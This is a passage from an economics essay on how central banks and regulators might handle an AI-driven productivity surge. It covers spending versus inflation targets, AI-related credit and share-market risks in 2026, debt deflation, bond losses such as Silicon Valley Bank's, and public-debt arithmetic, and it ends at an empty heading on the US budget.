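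Inflation and price-level targets give the same results only if the bank always hits its target. Suppose growth jumps to 6 per cent and the bank fails to notice for a year, so spending grows 4 per cent and prices fall 2 per cent. With an inflation target, the bank then aims for 2 per cent inflation. With a price-level target, it has to return prices to their old path, which would take 6 per cent inflation to do in one year. In the case of 30 per cent growth, after the same delay, the bank would need 30 per cent inflation and 69 per cent growth in spending. A price-level target is therefore dangerous for a bank that may recognise a surge late.

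A nominal GDP target and a wage target would require different policies if AI lowered labour's share of income. If that share fell from 60 to 50 per cent over ten years, spending growth of 4 per cent a year would produce wage growth of only 2.1 per cent. To keep wages growing at 4 per cent, the central bank would have to raise spending growth to 5.9 per cent, which would help workers with debts. But average pay also rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs, so a central bank with a wage target might raise interest rates just as unemployment was rising.

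With a fixed money supply, the neutral rate is below zero in all four cases. At 6 per cent growth, money gains about 6 per cent a year in purchasing power while new investments earn 5 per cent, so people hold money instead of investing it. If mining added 2 per cent a year to the gold supply, the neutral rate would be 1 per cent, which would leave little room for interest rates to fall after a shock.

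A fixed money supply also cannot grow when people want to hold more money. If fear of losing their jobs led people to hold 10 per cent more money for each dollar they spend, total spending would fall by about 9 per cent. A central bank with a spending target would create more money to prevent this. Beckworth finds that from 1985 to 2007, when US spending growth was stable, changes in the money supply mostly offset changes in how quickly people spent it. From 1960 to 1979 they did not, and spending growth kept rising. Fixed-supply money therefore does not provide the steady spending that makes productivity-led deflation fairly safe.

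### Can the policy rate stay above zero?

Deflation does not always leave a central bank without room to cut interest rates. Under a nominal GDP target, each extra point of growth lowers inflation by one point, but in the table it also raises the natural rate by one point, so the neutral policy rate does not change:

(real growth − 1) + (spending growth − real growth) = spending growth − 1

With spending growth of 4 per cent, this comes to 3 per cent.

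The natural rate can rise by less than that and still keep the neutral policy rate above zero. At 6 per cent growth, it has to rise by at least a quarter of a point for each extra point of growth, and at 30 per cent growth, by about 0.86 points. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that his estimates imply a rise of about one point or more.

But the natural rate might not rise if the surge surprises people, as in one of the Chicago Fed's simulations, or if demand is weak, as Fornaro and Wolf warn. If growth then reached 6 per cent, a nominal GDP target would bring the policy rate to zero, while a 2 per cent inflation target would leave it at 3 per cent. A bank that adopts a nominal GDP target should therefore say in advance that it will raise the target if the policy rate gets close to zero and hiring is weak.

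A promise to make up for past shortfalls would also help. If spending falls below its path, people know that the bank will let it grow faster later, so they have less reason to cut back now. Beckworth estimates that returning US spending to its old path within two to four years of the 2009 recession would have raised inflation to a peak of 3.2 to 3.8 per cent. Actual inflation averaged 1.5 per cent in those years. The extra inflation would have lowered real interest rates at a time when the Fed's policy rate was stuck near zero.

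### Other objections to a spending target

Statisticians revise GDP for years after they first publish it, which complicates a spending target. Beckworth replies that the Taylor rule is harder to use, since it requires estimates of both real GDP and potential output. A spending target requires only nominal GDP, and the bank can aim at forecasts of it or check it against data on incomes and card payments. Because nominal GDP doesn't separate price from volume, it also isn't distorted when price indices miss falling prices. Revisions cause more trouble when the bank targets a path. If statisticians discover that spending was 1 per cent too high, the bank has to slow the economy to correct the error. It could avoid this by ignoring revisions more than a year or two old.

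Economists disagree about whether a central bank should change its spending target when potential growth changes. Jeffrey Frankel would reset it every three to five years, while Selgin would leave it alone. Beckworth also prefers to leave it alone, because by the time a central bank is sure that growth has changed, people have already built the new inflation rate into wages and loans. He calculates that if the Fed had kept spending growing 5 per cent a year since 1960, underlying inflation would have averaged about 2 per cent and ranged from 0.25 to 4 per cent.

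The choice is whether to allow lasting deflation. A bank that resets its spending target to bring inflation back to 2 per cent is targeting inflation with a long delay. The delay is harmless if growth rises to 3 per cent. At 6 per cent growth, prices would fall 9 per cent in the five years before the bank acted, and at 30 per cent they would fall 67 per cent.

Changing the target would also break a promise to people who have borrowed, saved or signed contracts under the 2 per cent inflation target. But those people also expected money incomes to grow about 4 per cent a year, and in a productivity surge the bank cannot meet both expectations. If it keeps incomes growing at 4 per cent, borrowers as a group can repay their debts as easily as they had planned, and lenders get a share of the surge. Keeping inflation at 2 per cent would instead give borrowers a windfall. Steady income growth seems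 the fairer choice, because people pay their debts out of income, though it would not help those whose incomes fall behind.

Finally, falling prices might not bring the expected benefits if a few AI companies dominate the economy. elsiejang1 fears that a monopoly would keep productivity gains as profit instead of lowering its prices. Prices would still have to fall if output grew faster than spending, but a monopoly would do harm by producing less than it could, which would slow the growth of output, and by taking a larger share of income. A spending target would prevent neither harm, so governments would need to use competition policy and taxes.

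### How a central bank would change its target

Lenzu argues that central banks need not change their objectives because of AI, only how they pursue them, for instance by paying more attention to firms' costs. That seems right for the surge most economists expect. At 3 per cent growth, a spending target and an inflation target produce inflation rates only one percentage point apart, and a flexible central bank could tolerate 1 per cent inflation. At 6 per cent growth, the arguments from debts and wages favour a spending target, provided that the natural rate has risen. At 30 per cent growth, money wages would have to rise by a third every year under the inflation target, and prices would have to fall by a fifth every year under the spending target. A target between the two may be safer. If spending grew 15 per cent a year, prices would fall about 12 per cent a year and the neutral policy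 rate would be about 14 per cent, well above zero.

Congress gives the Fed its goals, but the Fed chose the 2 per cent figure itself. Beckworth argues that a spending target satisfies the requirement for stable prices because it limits inflation in the long run. This is convincing if inflation still averages about 2 per cent, but much less so if the Fed plans to let prices fall every year. In that case the Fed would be wise to ask Congress for explicit approval. In Britain the government would have to rewrite the target, and the ECB would have to explain how steady deflation counts as price stability.

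The Fed could prepare for the change without committing itself. Beckworth (2024), in *The Fed's 2024–25 Framework Review*, proposes using a path for nominal GDP as a benchmark within the existing mandate. His earlier paper suggests putting a forecast of nominal GDP at the top of the Fed's published projections and adding a spending rule to the policy rules on its website. In simplified form, such a rule is

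policy rate = neutral policy rate + ½ (forecast spending growth − target growth) + ½ (gap between spending and its target path)

The weights of one half are illustrative. If the neutral policy rate is 3 per cent, forecasters expect spending to grow 6 per cent against a target of 4 per cent, and spending is already 1 per cent above its target path, the rule gives a policy rate of 3 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 4.5 per cent. Publishing this figure for a few years would show how often it differed from the Taylor rule's and which was the better guide for setting rates.

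When the bank announces the new regime, it has to say where the spending path starts. US inflation has been above target for more than five years, so if the path continued the earlier spending trend, the Fed would have to tighten policy and slow the economy to return to it. Starting from current spending avoids this but means the past inflation is never reversed. The announcement should also give the path's growth rate, how the bank will treat data revisions, the date of the next review and the conditions for raising the target near the zero lower bound.

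Most people have never heard of nominal GDP, but they understand wages. Beckworth recalls that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed after the 2008 crisis, had trouble explaining to Congress why he wanted more inflation, and thinks Congress would have been more receptive to a call for faster income growth. In a surge, the bank could say that it will keep average incomes growing about 4 per cent a year and that lower prices will let those incomes buy more. It should say so before prices start to fall, because announcing it afterwards would look like an excuse for missing the old target.

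## Restraining a boom in credit and share prices

A central bank can meet its target for inflation, wages or total spending while lenders and investors take on dangerous risks. A productivity surge makes this more likely. Falling costs hold inflation down, so the bank sees no reason to raise its policy rate, and firms expect large profits and borrow against them.

Suppose the policy rate is too low, so excess spending adds 1.5 percentage points to inflation, while lower production costs subtract 1.5 points. Inflation stays at 2 per cent, so policy looks right. But if debts grow 10 per cent a year and incomes 6 per cent, debt rises from 100 to 120 per cent of income in five years.

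The danger grows as borrowers and lenders become more optimistic. In the next table, firms borrow three times the income they expect to have in five years, but growth turns out to be 2 per cent.

| Real growth that firms expect | Shortfall in income after five years | Debt as a multiple of actual income |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 3.0 |
| 3% | 5% | 3.2 |
| 6% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 30% | 70% | 10.1 |

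The middle column shows the percentage of their loans that lenders lose if firms can carry debts of only three times their income. Most banks could survive a 5 per cent loss on such loans, but few lenders of any kind could survive 70 per cent.

### The United States in the 1920s

US manufacturers raised output per hour by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, helped by electric motors and assembly lines. Consumer prices were almost the same in 1929 as in 1922. In August 1927 the New York Fed cut the rate at which it lent to banks from 4 to 3.5 per cent, because the economy was in a mild recession and lower American rates would help Britain keep its gold. Over the next two years share prices roughly doubled, and loans to people buying shares rose from about $3.5 billion to $8.5 billion.

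The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that stable prices had hidden the Fed's mistake. He reasoned, much as Selgin does, that keeping prices steady while costs fell required extra credit, which financed more projects than people's savings could support. On this view, the slump resulted from the boom, which the 1927 rate cut had prolonged.

In their 1963 history of American money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that there was no inflationary boom to correct in the 1920s, because money had grown slowly and prices had not risen. They criticised the Fed for raising rates in 1928 and 1929 to stop speculation, and above all for letting the money supply shrink by a third afterwards.

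The figures for total spending support Friedman and Schwartz. Spending was about the same in 1928 as in 1926, and consumer prices fell about 3 per cent over those two years, so even a central bank that followed Selgin's productivity norm would hardly have thought policy too loose. Hayek's account fits the growth of lending better. But low interest rates can't explain the last year of the boom. The New York Fed had raised its rate to 5 per cent by July 1928, and the rate on overnight loans to share buyers briefly reached 20 per cent in March 1929, yet shares kept rising until September.

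### Low interest rates in 2001–04

The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5 per cent at the start of 2001 to 1 per cent in June 2003 and left it there for a year. It made the early cuts in response to the dot-com crash and a recession. By 2003 the economy was recovering, but inflation was only about 1.5 per cent and officials feared deflation. Output per hour was growing more than 3 per cent a year, so lower costs accounted for part of the low inflation. Selgin, Beckworth and Bahadir argue that the Fed mistook this for a sign of weak demand, kept its rate too low and contributed to the housing boom. House prices rose by about a third between early 2001 and mid-2004.

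Their case depends on the natural rate. Unemployment was just over 6 per cent in mid-2003, so assume that output was 2 per cent below potential. With a natural rate of 1 per cent, the Taylor rule gives

1 + 1.5 + ½ × (1.5 − 2) + ½ × (−2) = 1.25 per cent

That is close to what the Fed did. If faster productivity growth had raised the natural rate to 3 per cent, the rule would have given 3.25 per cent. But firms had cut investment after the dot-com crash, which probably pushed the natural rate down.

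Total US spending grew only about 3 per cent in both 2001 and 2002, so a spending target would also have supported low rates then. It would have required higher rates by 2004, when spending grew more than 6 per cent. The Bank of England never cut rates below 3.5 per cent in those years, yet British house prices still soared. Low rates probably enlarged the US boom, but careless mortgage lending did more to make it dangerous.

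### How companies pay for AI

AI investment is still small relative to the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues put US spending on data centres and IT factories at 0.8 per cent of GDP, while US housebuilding exceeded 6 per cent before the 2008 crisis. But the industry expects global AI investment to grow from $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, and companies can no longer fund it all from earnings. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology firms invested more than their operations earned for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics.

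They have borrowed the difference, partly by selling bonds. AI firms sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, which raised their share of bond sales by non-financial companies from about 4 to 8 per cent. They also use private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Citing an earlier BIS bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues report that private credit loans to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025, or 8 per cent of all private credit.

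The newest official figures show faster borrowing. The Bank of England put global debt used to finance AI investment at $450 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to a September report by Oral (*İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı*, 2026). In November the Bank expected the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank estimated their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees for separate companies that own the data centres, so the hyperscalers' accounts understate what they may have to pay.

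Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for any AI. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such deals make it hard to judge how much real demand there is.

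In November, the Bank of England worried most that these connections would spread trouble from one market to another. It also thought that AI borrowing might be raising real interest rates around the world. If so, governments and homebuyers are already paying more to borrow because of the boom.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent and closed about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, Morningstar reports, and then regained part of it. By 4 December the index was slightly below its 5 November close, based on Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

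A fall of this size is manageable if it stays in the share market. Economists commonly estimate that households cut their spending by about 3 cents for each dollar they lose on shares. A loss of $4 trillion would reduce spending by $120 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, and by less if foreigners own some of the shares. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the falls worse by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets had suffered little. It warned that in a bigger shock, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses.

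The falls don't show whether AI shares were overpriced. econjared argues in *Updating our AI bubble call* that they probably were, because AI spending and valuations had moved even further ahead of profits. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, however, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from the scale of investment that companies expect long-run growth of about 7 per cent a year, though with substantial risk. Growth that high could justify very high share prices, but it is faster than in the 6 per cent case, and most economists expect closer to 2 or 3 per cent. Unless those economists are badly wrong, many AI investments will earn less than their backers hope.

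### When optimism pays for the capital that justifies it

Overpriced shares may still leave something useful behind. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes a boom in which investors are too optimistic, prices later fall, and the economy nevertheless ends up permanently richer. The model works as follows:

1. Investors believe that AI capital earns more than it really does, so existing data centres become worth more than they cost to build.
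2. Firms build more of them. The owners of capital consume less to pay for this, and the interest rate rises.
3. AI takes over some tasks, which moves income from workers to owners. Owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer, so they become willing to accept a lower return.
4. Once there is enough capital, its ordinary return is sufficient to keep investors holding it, and the economy no longer needs their optimism.

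The third step makes the result possible. In the long run, the interest rate in the model is

interest rate = impatience ÷ (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

where θ measures how much owners value wealth for its own sake. If impatience is 6 per cent and growing wealth raises the second term in the brackets from 0.5 to 2, the interest rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent. Data centres that were unprofitable at the old rate can then pay their way.

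Investors gradually learn that the extra return does not exist, and the boom succeeds only if they learn slowly enough. In the next table, they start by expecting an extra return of 4 percentage points, and after t years they expect 4 ÷ (1 + learning speed × t). The learning speed is 0.2 in the slow case and 0.6 in the fast one. The table is illustrative and, for simplicity, uses the same pace of building in both cases until the crash.

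| Year | Extra return investors must believe in to keep the boom going | Belief with slow learning | Belief with fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | crash |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | – |
| 6 | 0 | 1.8 | – |

With slow learning, the economy has enough capital by year 6, so share prices can fall without undoing the transition. With fast learning, investors lose faith during the second year. Share prices drop at once, firms stop replacing worn-out equipment, and the economy returns to where it started. Lane describes a more fragile version of the model, in which a loss of confidence can cause a crash by itself.

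Caballero quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the world "was enormously enriched" by what it had built between 1925 and 1929. A central bank that ended such a boom early could therefore prevent a lasting gain. But this does not justify encouraging overpriced shares, since nobody knows how much capital is enough. Caballero's model also leaves out debt, banks and unemployment, so workers' wages never fall below their starting level, even after a crash. In reality, many workers could lose their jobs if a boom failed. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so they would leave a smaller lasting gain than railways did.

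### Inflation and financial stress together

Credit was easy and inflation was low in the 1920s and 2001–04, but Lenzu warns that AI could bring high inflation and a fragile financial system at the same time. Higher costs can push up inflation during the dip in the productivity J-curve, while investors are lending and bidding up share prices in expectation of the later gains. If the central bank raises rates, it may cause a crash before the gains arrive. If it keeps rates low to protect borrowers, inflation gets worse.

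For example, suppose that inflation is 4 per cent, the natural rate is 1 per cent and there is no output gap. The Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 6 per cent. AI companies that pay 1.5 points above the policy rate borrow at 7.5 per cent. If frightened lenders raise that margin to 5 points, the companies pay 11 per cent. The central bank would have to cut its rate to 2.5 per cent to bring their borrowing costs back to 7.5 per cent, even though the Taylor rule still gives 6 per cent at that level of inflation.

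Lenders could also all cut lending at the same time. Lenzu points out that insurers, pension funds and asset managers hold many of the same AI debts. He also cites evidence from Italy that banks using AI to assess borrowers lent more in normal times but cut lending more sharply in crises. Lane adds that expensive energy could make AI less profitable, lowering the value of AI shares and debts. If firms then replaced workers with AI in the downturn, consumption would fall too.

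The United States in late 2026 partly fits Lenzu's description. Inflation is well above target, AI companies have large debts and investors are nervous. But output per hour is growing, and AI is probably not the main cause of the inflation. The danger would be greater if productivity slowed while AI firms kept borrowing.

### Higher interest rates

Raising the policy rate affects every lender, including funds that bank regulators cannot reach, but it restrains ordinary borrowers more than optimistic ones. If the rate on a 30-year mortgage rises from 6 to 7 per cent, the monthly payment rises by 11 per cent. A company that expects to earn 20 per cent on a data centre will probably still build it if its borrowing rate rises by the same amount.

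Sweden's central bank raised its rate from 0.25 to 2 per cent in 2010 and 2011, partly because it worried about household debt. Inflation then fell below target while unemployment stayed high, and by late 2014 the bank had cut the rate to zero. If an AI surge is real, setting rates higher than inflation and employment require would similarly raise unemployment and delay useful investment. But if the surge has raised the natural rate, the policy rate should rise anyway, which will also slow credit growth.

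Inflation already gives the Fed enough reason to raise rates. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some US policymakers had raised the possibility of a half-point increase in December. A further increase to bring down share prices would be hard to justify after they have fallen so much.

### Bank capital and lending limits

Regulators can make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses. A bank with £13 billion of capital and a 13 per cent requirement can make loans of £100 billion, adjusted for risk. If the requirement rises to 14 per cent, it can make only £93 billion unless it raises more capital. If the surge proves real, the drawback is some lost lending in the meantime, and regulators can lower the requirement at any time.

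The Bank of England, by contrast, announced plans to lower some of banks' minimum capital requirements in the same month that it warned about AI debt. It would keep its overall benchmark at 13 per cent, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). It also kept an extra 2 per cent buffer that it can release in a crisis, as Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) puts the possible increase in lending capacity at £175 billion. Reversing the change later would remove about as much capacity, though banks might not have used all of it.

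Banks may not need more capital against AI loans, because they make few of them directly. But the ECB warns that banks have close links with other investors who could lose heavily, so this seems a poor time to weaken banks' protection against losses. Denmark's central bank calls AI exposures a considerable risk and says it is crucial to keep the financial sector robust (Nationalbanken, *Globale risici understreger behovet for at fastholde robustheden i den finansielle sektor*, 2026).

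Limits on particular loans are more precise. A regulator could stop banks from lending more than 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, or for longer than its chips will last. Good projects could still go ahead if shareholders put in more money. But borrowers can turn to other lenders. When the Fed pressed banks in 1929 not to finance speculation in shares, companies and wealthy individuals lent the money instead.

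### Oversight of private credit

Central banks therefore need to know what lenders other than banks are doing. Regulators could require private credit funds to report which banks finance them, how much they have lent to AI companies and what guarantees hyperscalers have given. They could then test what would happen if AI revenue were half as large as expected. Reporting and testing would do little harm even if the surge proved real, since they would not stop any sound loans. But they would not stop bad loans either, so regulators would also need the power to limit the funds' borrowing if the tests showed a serious danger.

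### Cleaning up afterwards

A central bank can also wait for a crash and then cut rates and lend to sound banks. This does no harm if the surge is real and no crash comes. It worked fairly well after 2000, when shareholders bore most of the losses, but poorly after 2008, when households and banks were deep in debt. As AI companies borrow more, a crash would look more like the 2008 one. Investors may also take more risks if they expect a rescue.

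High inflation would limit how far the central bank could cut interest rates. It could still support one market without loosening policy for the whole economy. In 2022, for instance, the Bank of England bought government bonds for a few weeks to stop forced selling by pension funds, and soon afterwards raised its policy rate.

### What should trigger each measure

| Measure | Cost if the surge is real | Signs that it is time to act |
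|---|---|---|
| Higher policy rate | Fewer jobs and less investment, including outside AI | Total spending or inflation is above target and credit is growing quickly in many industries |
| More bank capital | Somewhat less bank lending | Banks' loans, including those to investment funds, outgrow borrowers' incomes for a year or more |
| Limits on AI loans | Some good projects start later or need more shareholders' money | Loans outlast the equipment, or borrowers can repay only if AI revenue multiplies |
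| Reporting by private credit funds | Paperwork | Regulators cannot trace who would bear the losses |
| Emergency lending | Nothing unless there is a crash | Sound firms cannot renew their loans, or investors have to sell assets at any price |

Share prices are not among the signs because they can fall a long way without much harm if shareholders have not borrowed. However, Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a significant increase in debt-financed share buying by mid-2026. Credit growth also needs to be compared with growth in borrowers' nominal incomes. If real growth is 30 per cent and the central bank keeps inflation at 2 per cent, incomes grow 33 per cent a year and credit can safely grow almost as fast. If the bank instead keeps total spending growing at 4 per cent, credit growth of 10 per cent a year is a warning even during an enormous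 productivity surge.

Better reporting is already justified, since the Bank of England and the ECB both say that AI financing is opaque. If borrowing doubles again, limits on the riskiest AI loans are the sensible next step. Regulators should raise bank capital requirements before a crash, because banks that are already losing money can usually meet a higher requirement only by lending less.

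## Carrying old debts, private and public

Many debts will already be years old when a productivity surge arrives. A homeowner who took out a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage in 2021 fixed the payments in money terms until 2051, and so did a government that sold 30-year bonds that year. If borrowers' money incomes fall, they may be unable to pay. Lenders take the loss if interest rates jump, because borrowers keep their cheap loans.

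### How debt deflation works

The American economist Irving Fisher described debt deflation in 1933, having lost his own fortune in the crash of 1929. In simplified form, his spiral runs as follows:

1. Borrowers owe too much, and some shock frightens them or their lenders.
2. They sell goods, shares and property quickly to raise cash, which pushes prices down.
3. They use the cash to repay their banks. Repaying a bank loan cancels the deposit that the borrower pays with, so the money supply shrinks and total spending falls.
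4. Prices fall further, and every remaining dollar of debt becomes harder to repay.
5. Profits fall, so firms cut output and jobs, and some go bankrupt.
6. People lose confidence and hoard money, which lowers spending again.
7. Nominal interest rates fall, but prices fall faster, so real rates rise.

Fisher estimated that by early 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 per cent, while a dollar bought about 75 per cent more at wholesale prices. The real burden of their debts had therefore risen by 40 per cent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

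Falling prices do not start this spiral if money incomes keep growing. Suppose a household owes three times its yearly income and pays only the interest. If its income grows 4 per cent a year, the debt falls to about twice its income after ten years, even if prices are falling. If its income shrinks 2 per cent a year, the ratio rises to about 3.7 over the same period.

Koenig describes another effect that makes the spiral harder to stop. When borrowers' incomes fall unexpectedly, lenders fear defaults and tighten their standards. Borrowers then have to spend less, which lowers the natural rate, possibly below the lowest rate the central bank can set.

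### Borrowers whose own income falls

Steady growth in average income does not protect a borrower who loses a well-paid job. Suppose a software developer earns $150,000 a year and owes $450,000 on a mortgage at 6 per cent. The interest is $27,000 a year, or 18 per cent of income. If AI takes over the work and the developer finds another job at $75,000, the interest rises to 36 per cent of income. Even if pay in the new job grows 4 per cent a year, it will take about 18 years to reach $150,000.

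Recent graduates with student loans are exposed too, as are homeowners in towns where several employers cut the same kind of job. House prices there may fall just when people need to sell.

A firm can suffer a debt deflation of its own while the rest of the economy prospers. If AI halves the price of translation and an agency sells 50 per cent more of it, the agency's revenue still falls by a quarter, but its bank loan stays the same.

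Koenig explains that lenders rarely offer loans whose payments fall with the borrower's income, because such borrowers would have less reason to keep their incomes up, and people who expected trouble would be the most eager to sign. Linking payments to average income would avoid both problems but would do little for the developer. That leaves bankruptcy, which limits what a ruined borrower has to repay but is slow and expensive. A central bank cannot prevent these individual losses, but it can find out which banks have lent heavily to people in exposed occupations and check that those banks could survive a wave of defaults.

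### When interest rates jump

A successful surge can instead hurt lenders by raising yields. A bond's payments are fixed, so when new bonds offer higher yields, the price of old ones has to fall until they are equally attractive. For example, a zero-coupon bond that makes a single payment of $100 in ten years is worth $61.39 at a yield of 5 per cent (100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰) and $46.32 at 8 per cent. If yields rise from 5 to 8 per cent, the holder loses about a quarter of the bond's value, even though the borrower is as reliable as before.

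The next table assumes that zero-coupon bonds yield 5 per cent when investors expect 2 per cent growth, that yields rise one for one with expected growth, and that the central bank keeps inflation at 2 per cent.

| Real growth that investors come to expect | Yield | Loss on a ten-year bond | Loss on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | none | none |
| 3% | 6% | 9% | 25% |
| 6% | 9% | 31% | 67% |
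| 30% | 33% | 91% | over 99% |

If the central bank instead kept total spending growing 4 per cent a year, the neutral policy rate and the yields on ordinary bonds would hardly change. Inflation-linked bonds would lose value under either policy, because their price depends on the real rate.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, failed in this way in March 2023. Its deposits had roughly tripled in two years, to $189 billion at the end of 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. The Fed then raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4.5 per cent. By the end of 2022, bonds that the bank valued at $91 billion in its accounts would have sold for only $76 billion. Accounting rules let it ignore the $15 billion loss as long as it planned to hold the bonds until they matured, but the loss was nearly as large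 as its capital of about $16 billion.

Meanwhile, its customers were withdrawing cash to run their businesses. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

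The government then guaranteed all the deposits, and the Fed offered banks loans of up to a year against their bonds, counted at face value instead of market price. This stopped the panic without a cut in the policy rate, and the Fed raised rates again that month. But banks may take the same risk again if they expect the same help. Before a surge, regulators would do better to make banks count such losses against their capital and to test them against a rise in yields of 3 or 4 percentage points.

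### Homes, pensions and insurance

Most American mortgages have a fixed rate for up to 30 years, so a jump in rates costs lenders money but doesn't raise existing borrowers' payments. Most British borrowers fix their rate for only two to five years and would soon have to pay more. In an AI surge, though, an American homeowner who would have to swap a 3 per cent mortgage for one at 8 per cent has a strong reason not to move, even if the new jobs are in another city.

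Higher rates also reduce how much buyers can borrow. A payment of $2,000 a month for 30 years supports a loan of about $373,000 at 5 per cent but only $273,000 at 8 per cent, 27 per cent less. Buyers can afford the original loan again after about four years if their incomes grow 8 per cent a year, or about eight years if they grow 4 per cent. House prices are therefore most at risk of falling when interest rates rise in expectation of growth that comes late or raises the incomes of people other than home buyers.

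Pension funds often gain from higher rates, because the pensions they owe fall due later than the bonds they hold. When yields rise from 5 to 8 per cent, the present value of a pension payment due in 20 years falls by 43 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a ten-year bond. This paper gain may not help a fund that needs cash at once. British pension funds had used borrowed money to protect themselves against falling rates. When long-term yields rose by more than a percentage point within days in September 2022, their lenders demanded more collateral. This forced the funds to sell assets, and the Bank of England intervened to stop the forced selling.

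Life insurers also make long-term promises, but customers can often cash in their policies early. They are more likely to do so when new policies pay much better, and the insurer may then have to sell its bonds at a loss. Italian regulators froze withdrawals from the insurer Eurovita in 2023 for this reason.

Insurers are also at risk if AI lowers the natural rate. Seven Japanese life insurers failed between 1997 and 2001 after guaranteeing returns they could no longer earn. Regulators therefore need to test insurers against both higher and lower rates.

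### The arithmetic of public debt

Economists measure a government's debt against GDP, because a larger economy can pay more tax. The ratio changes as follows:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + GDP growth) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is the government's spending minus its revenue, leaving out interest. Growth and interest must both be nominal or both be real. At low rates, a simpler version is accurate enough:

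change in debt ratio ≈ primary deficit + (interest rate − growth) × debt ratio

Suppose that debt is 100 per cent of GDP and the primary deficit is 3 per cent. If the interest rate equals the growth rate, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by 3 points a year, and it still rises by about 3 if AI raises both rates by 2 points. The rise slows to about 1 point a year if growth is 2 points above the interest rate, and speeds up to about 5 if it is 2 points below. The Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, points out that the gap between the two rates matters more when debt is high. With debt at 50 per cent of GDP, a gap of 2 points would change the ratio by only 1 point a year.

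The interest rate in the formula is the average on all the government's debt. Old bonds keep their original rate until they mature, so a jump in market rates raises that average slowly. In the next table, the average starts at 4 per cent, and the government refinances a fifth of its original debt each year at a rate equal to the nominal growth investors expect. Debt starts at 100 per cent of GDP, the primary deficit is 3 per cent and inflation is 2 per cent.

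| Real growth that investors expect | Debt after five years if that growth arrives | Yearly interest bill by then, share of GDP | Debt after five years if growth is only 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115% | 4% | 115% |
| 3% | 113% | 5% | 118% |
| 6% | 108% | 8% | 128% |
| 30% | 76% | 18% | 237% |

(Investors would of course give up on 30 per cent growth long before five years had passed.)

Old fixed-rate debt gives the government a windfall in a real surge, at the expense of its bondholders. At 6 per cent growth, the government owes 108 per cent of GDP after five years, compared with 115 per cent if all its debt had moved to the new rate at once. If the surge fails, the old debt hides the damage at first. In the 6 per cent row, a government whose economy keeps growing at 2 per cent sees its debt ratio rise by less than 4 points in the first year but by almost 8 in the fifth.

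The interest bill can become a problem even when the debt ratio is falling. In the 30 per cent case it reaches 18 per cent of GDP, slightly more than the US federal government collects in revenue. The government could pay only by borrowing constantly, and if lenders briefly lost confidence, it could be unable to refinance.

### When income moves from wages to profits

Governments need revenue to grow with the economy, but most tax wages more heavily than profits. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use an average federal tax rate of 25.9 per cent for the top fifth of US households. They assume a rate of 15 per cent for extra capital income from AI, partly because owners can put off tax on shares until they sell them.

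To see what this does to revenue, round the higher rate to 26 per cent and apply it to all wages. With a labour share of 60 per cent, revenue is

0.60 × 26 + 0.40 × 15 = 21.6 per cent of GDP

If the labour share falls to 50 per cent, revenue drops to 20.5 per cent of output. Output would then have to be about 5 per cent higher to raise the same amount of money, and the government may need more money than before to help people who have lost their jobs.

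The US labour share fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Gregory Daco told the magazine that the productivity gains behind the decline mostly predate the AI boom. The ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy institute, argues that governments should not redesign their taxes on the assumption that wages will shrink, since most displaced workers will find other jobs. The ITIF is right that revenue is unlikely to fall outright. At the tax rates above, if output were 16 per cent higher, the labour share would have to drop from 60 to about 33 per cent before revenue fell. But if a government's spending on pensions and health care keeps pace with GDP, it has a problem as soon as revenue grows more slowly than GDP.

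### What AI could do to the US budget

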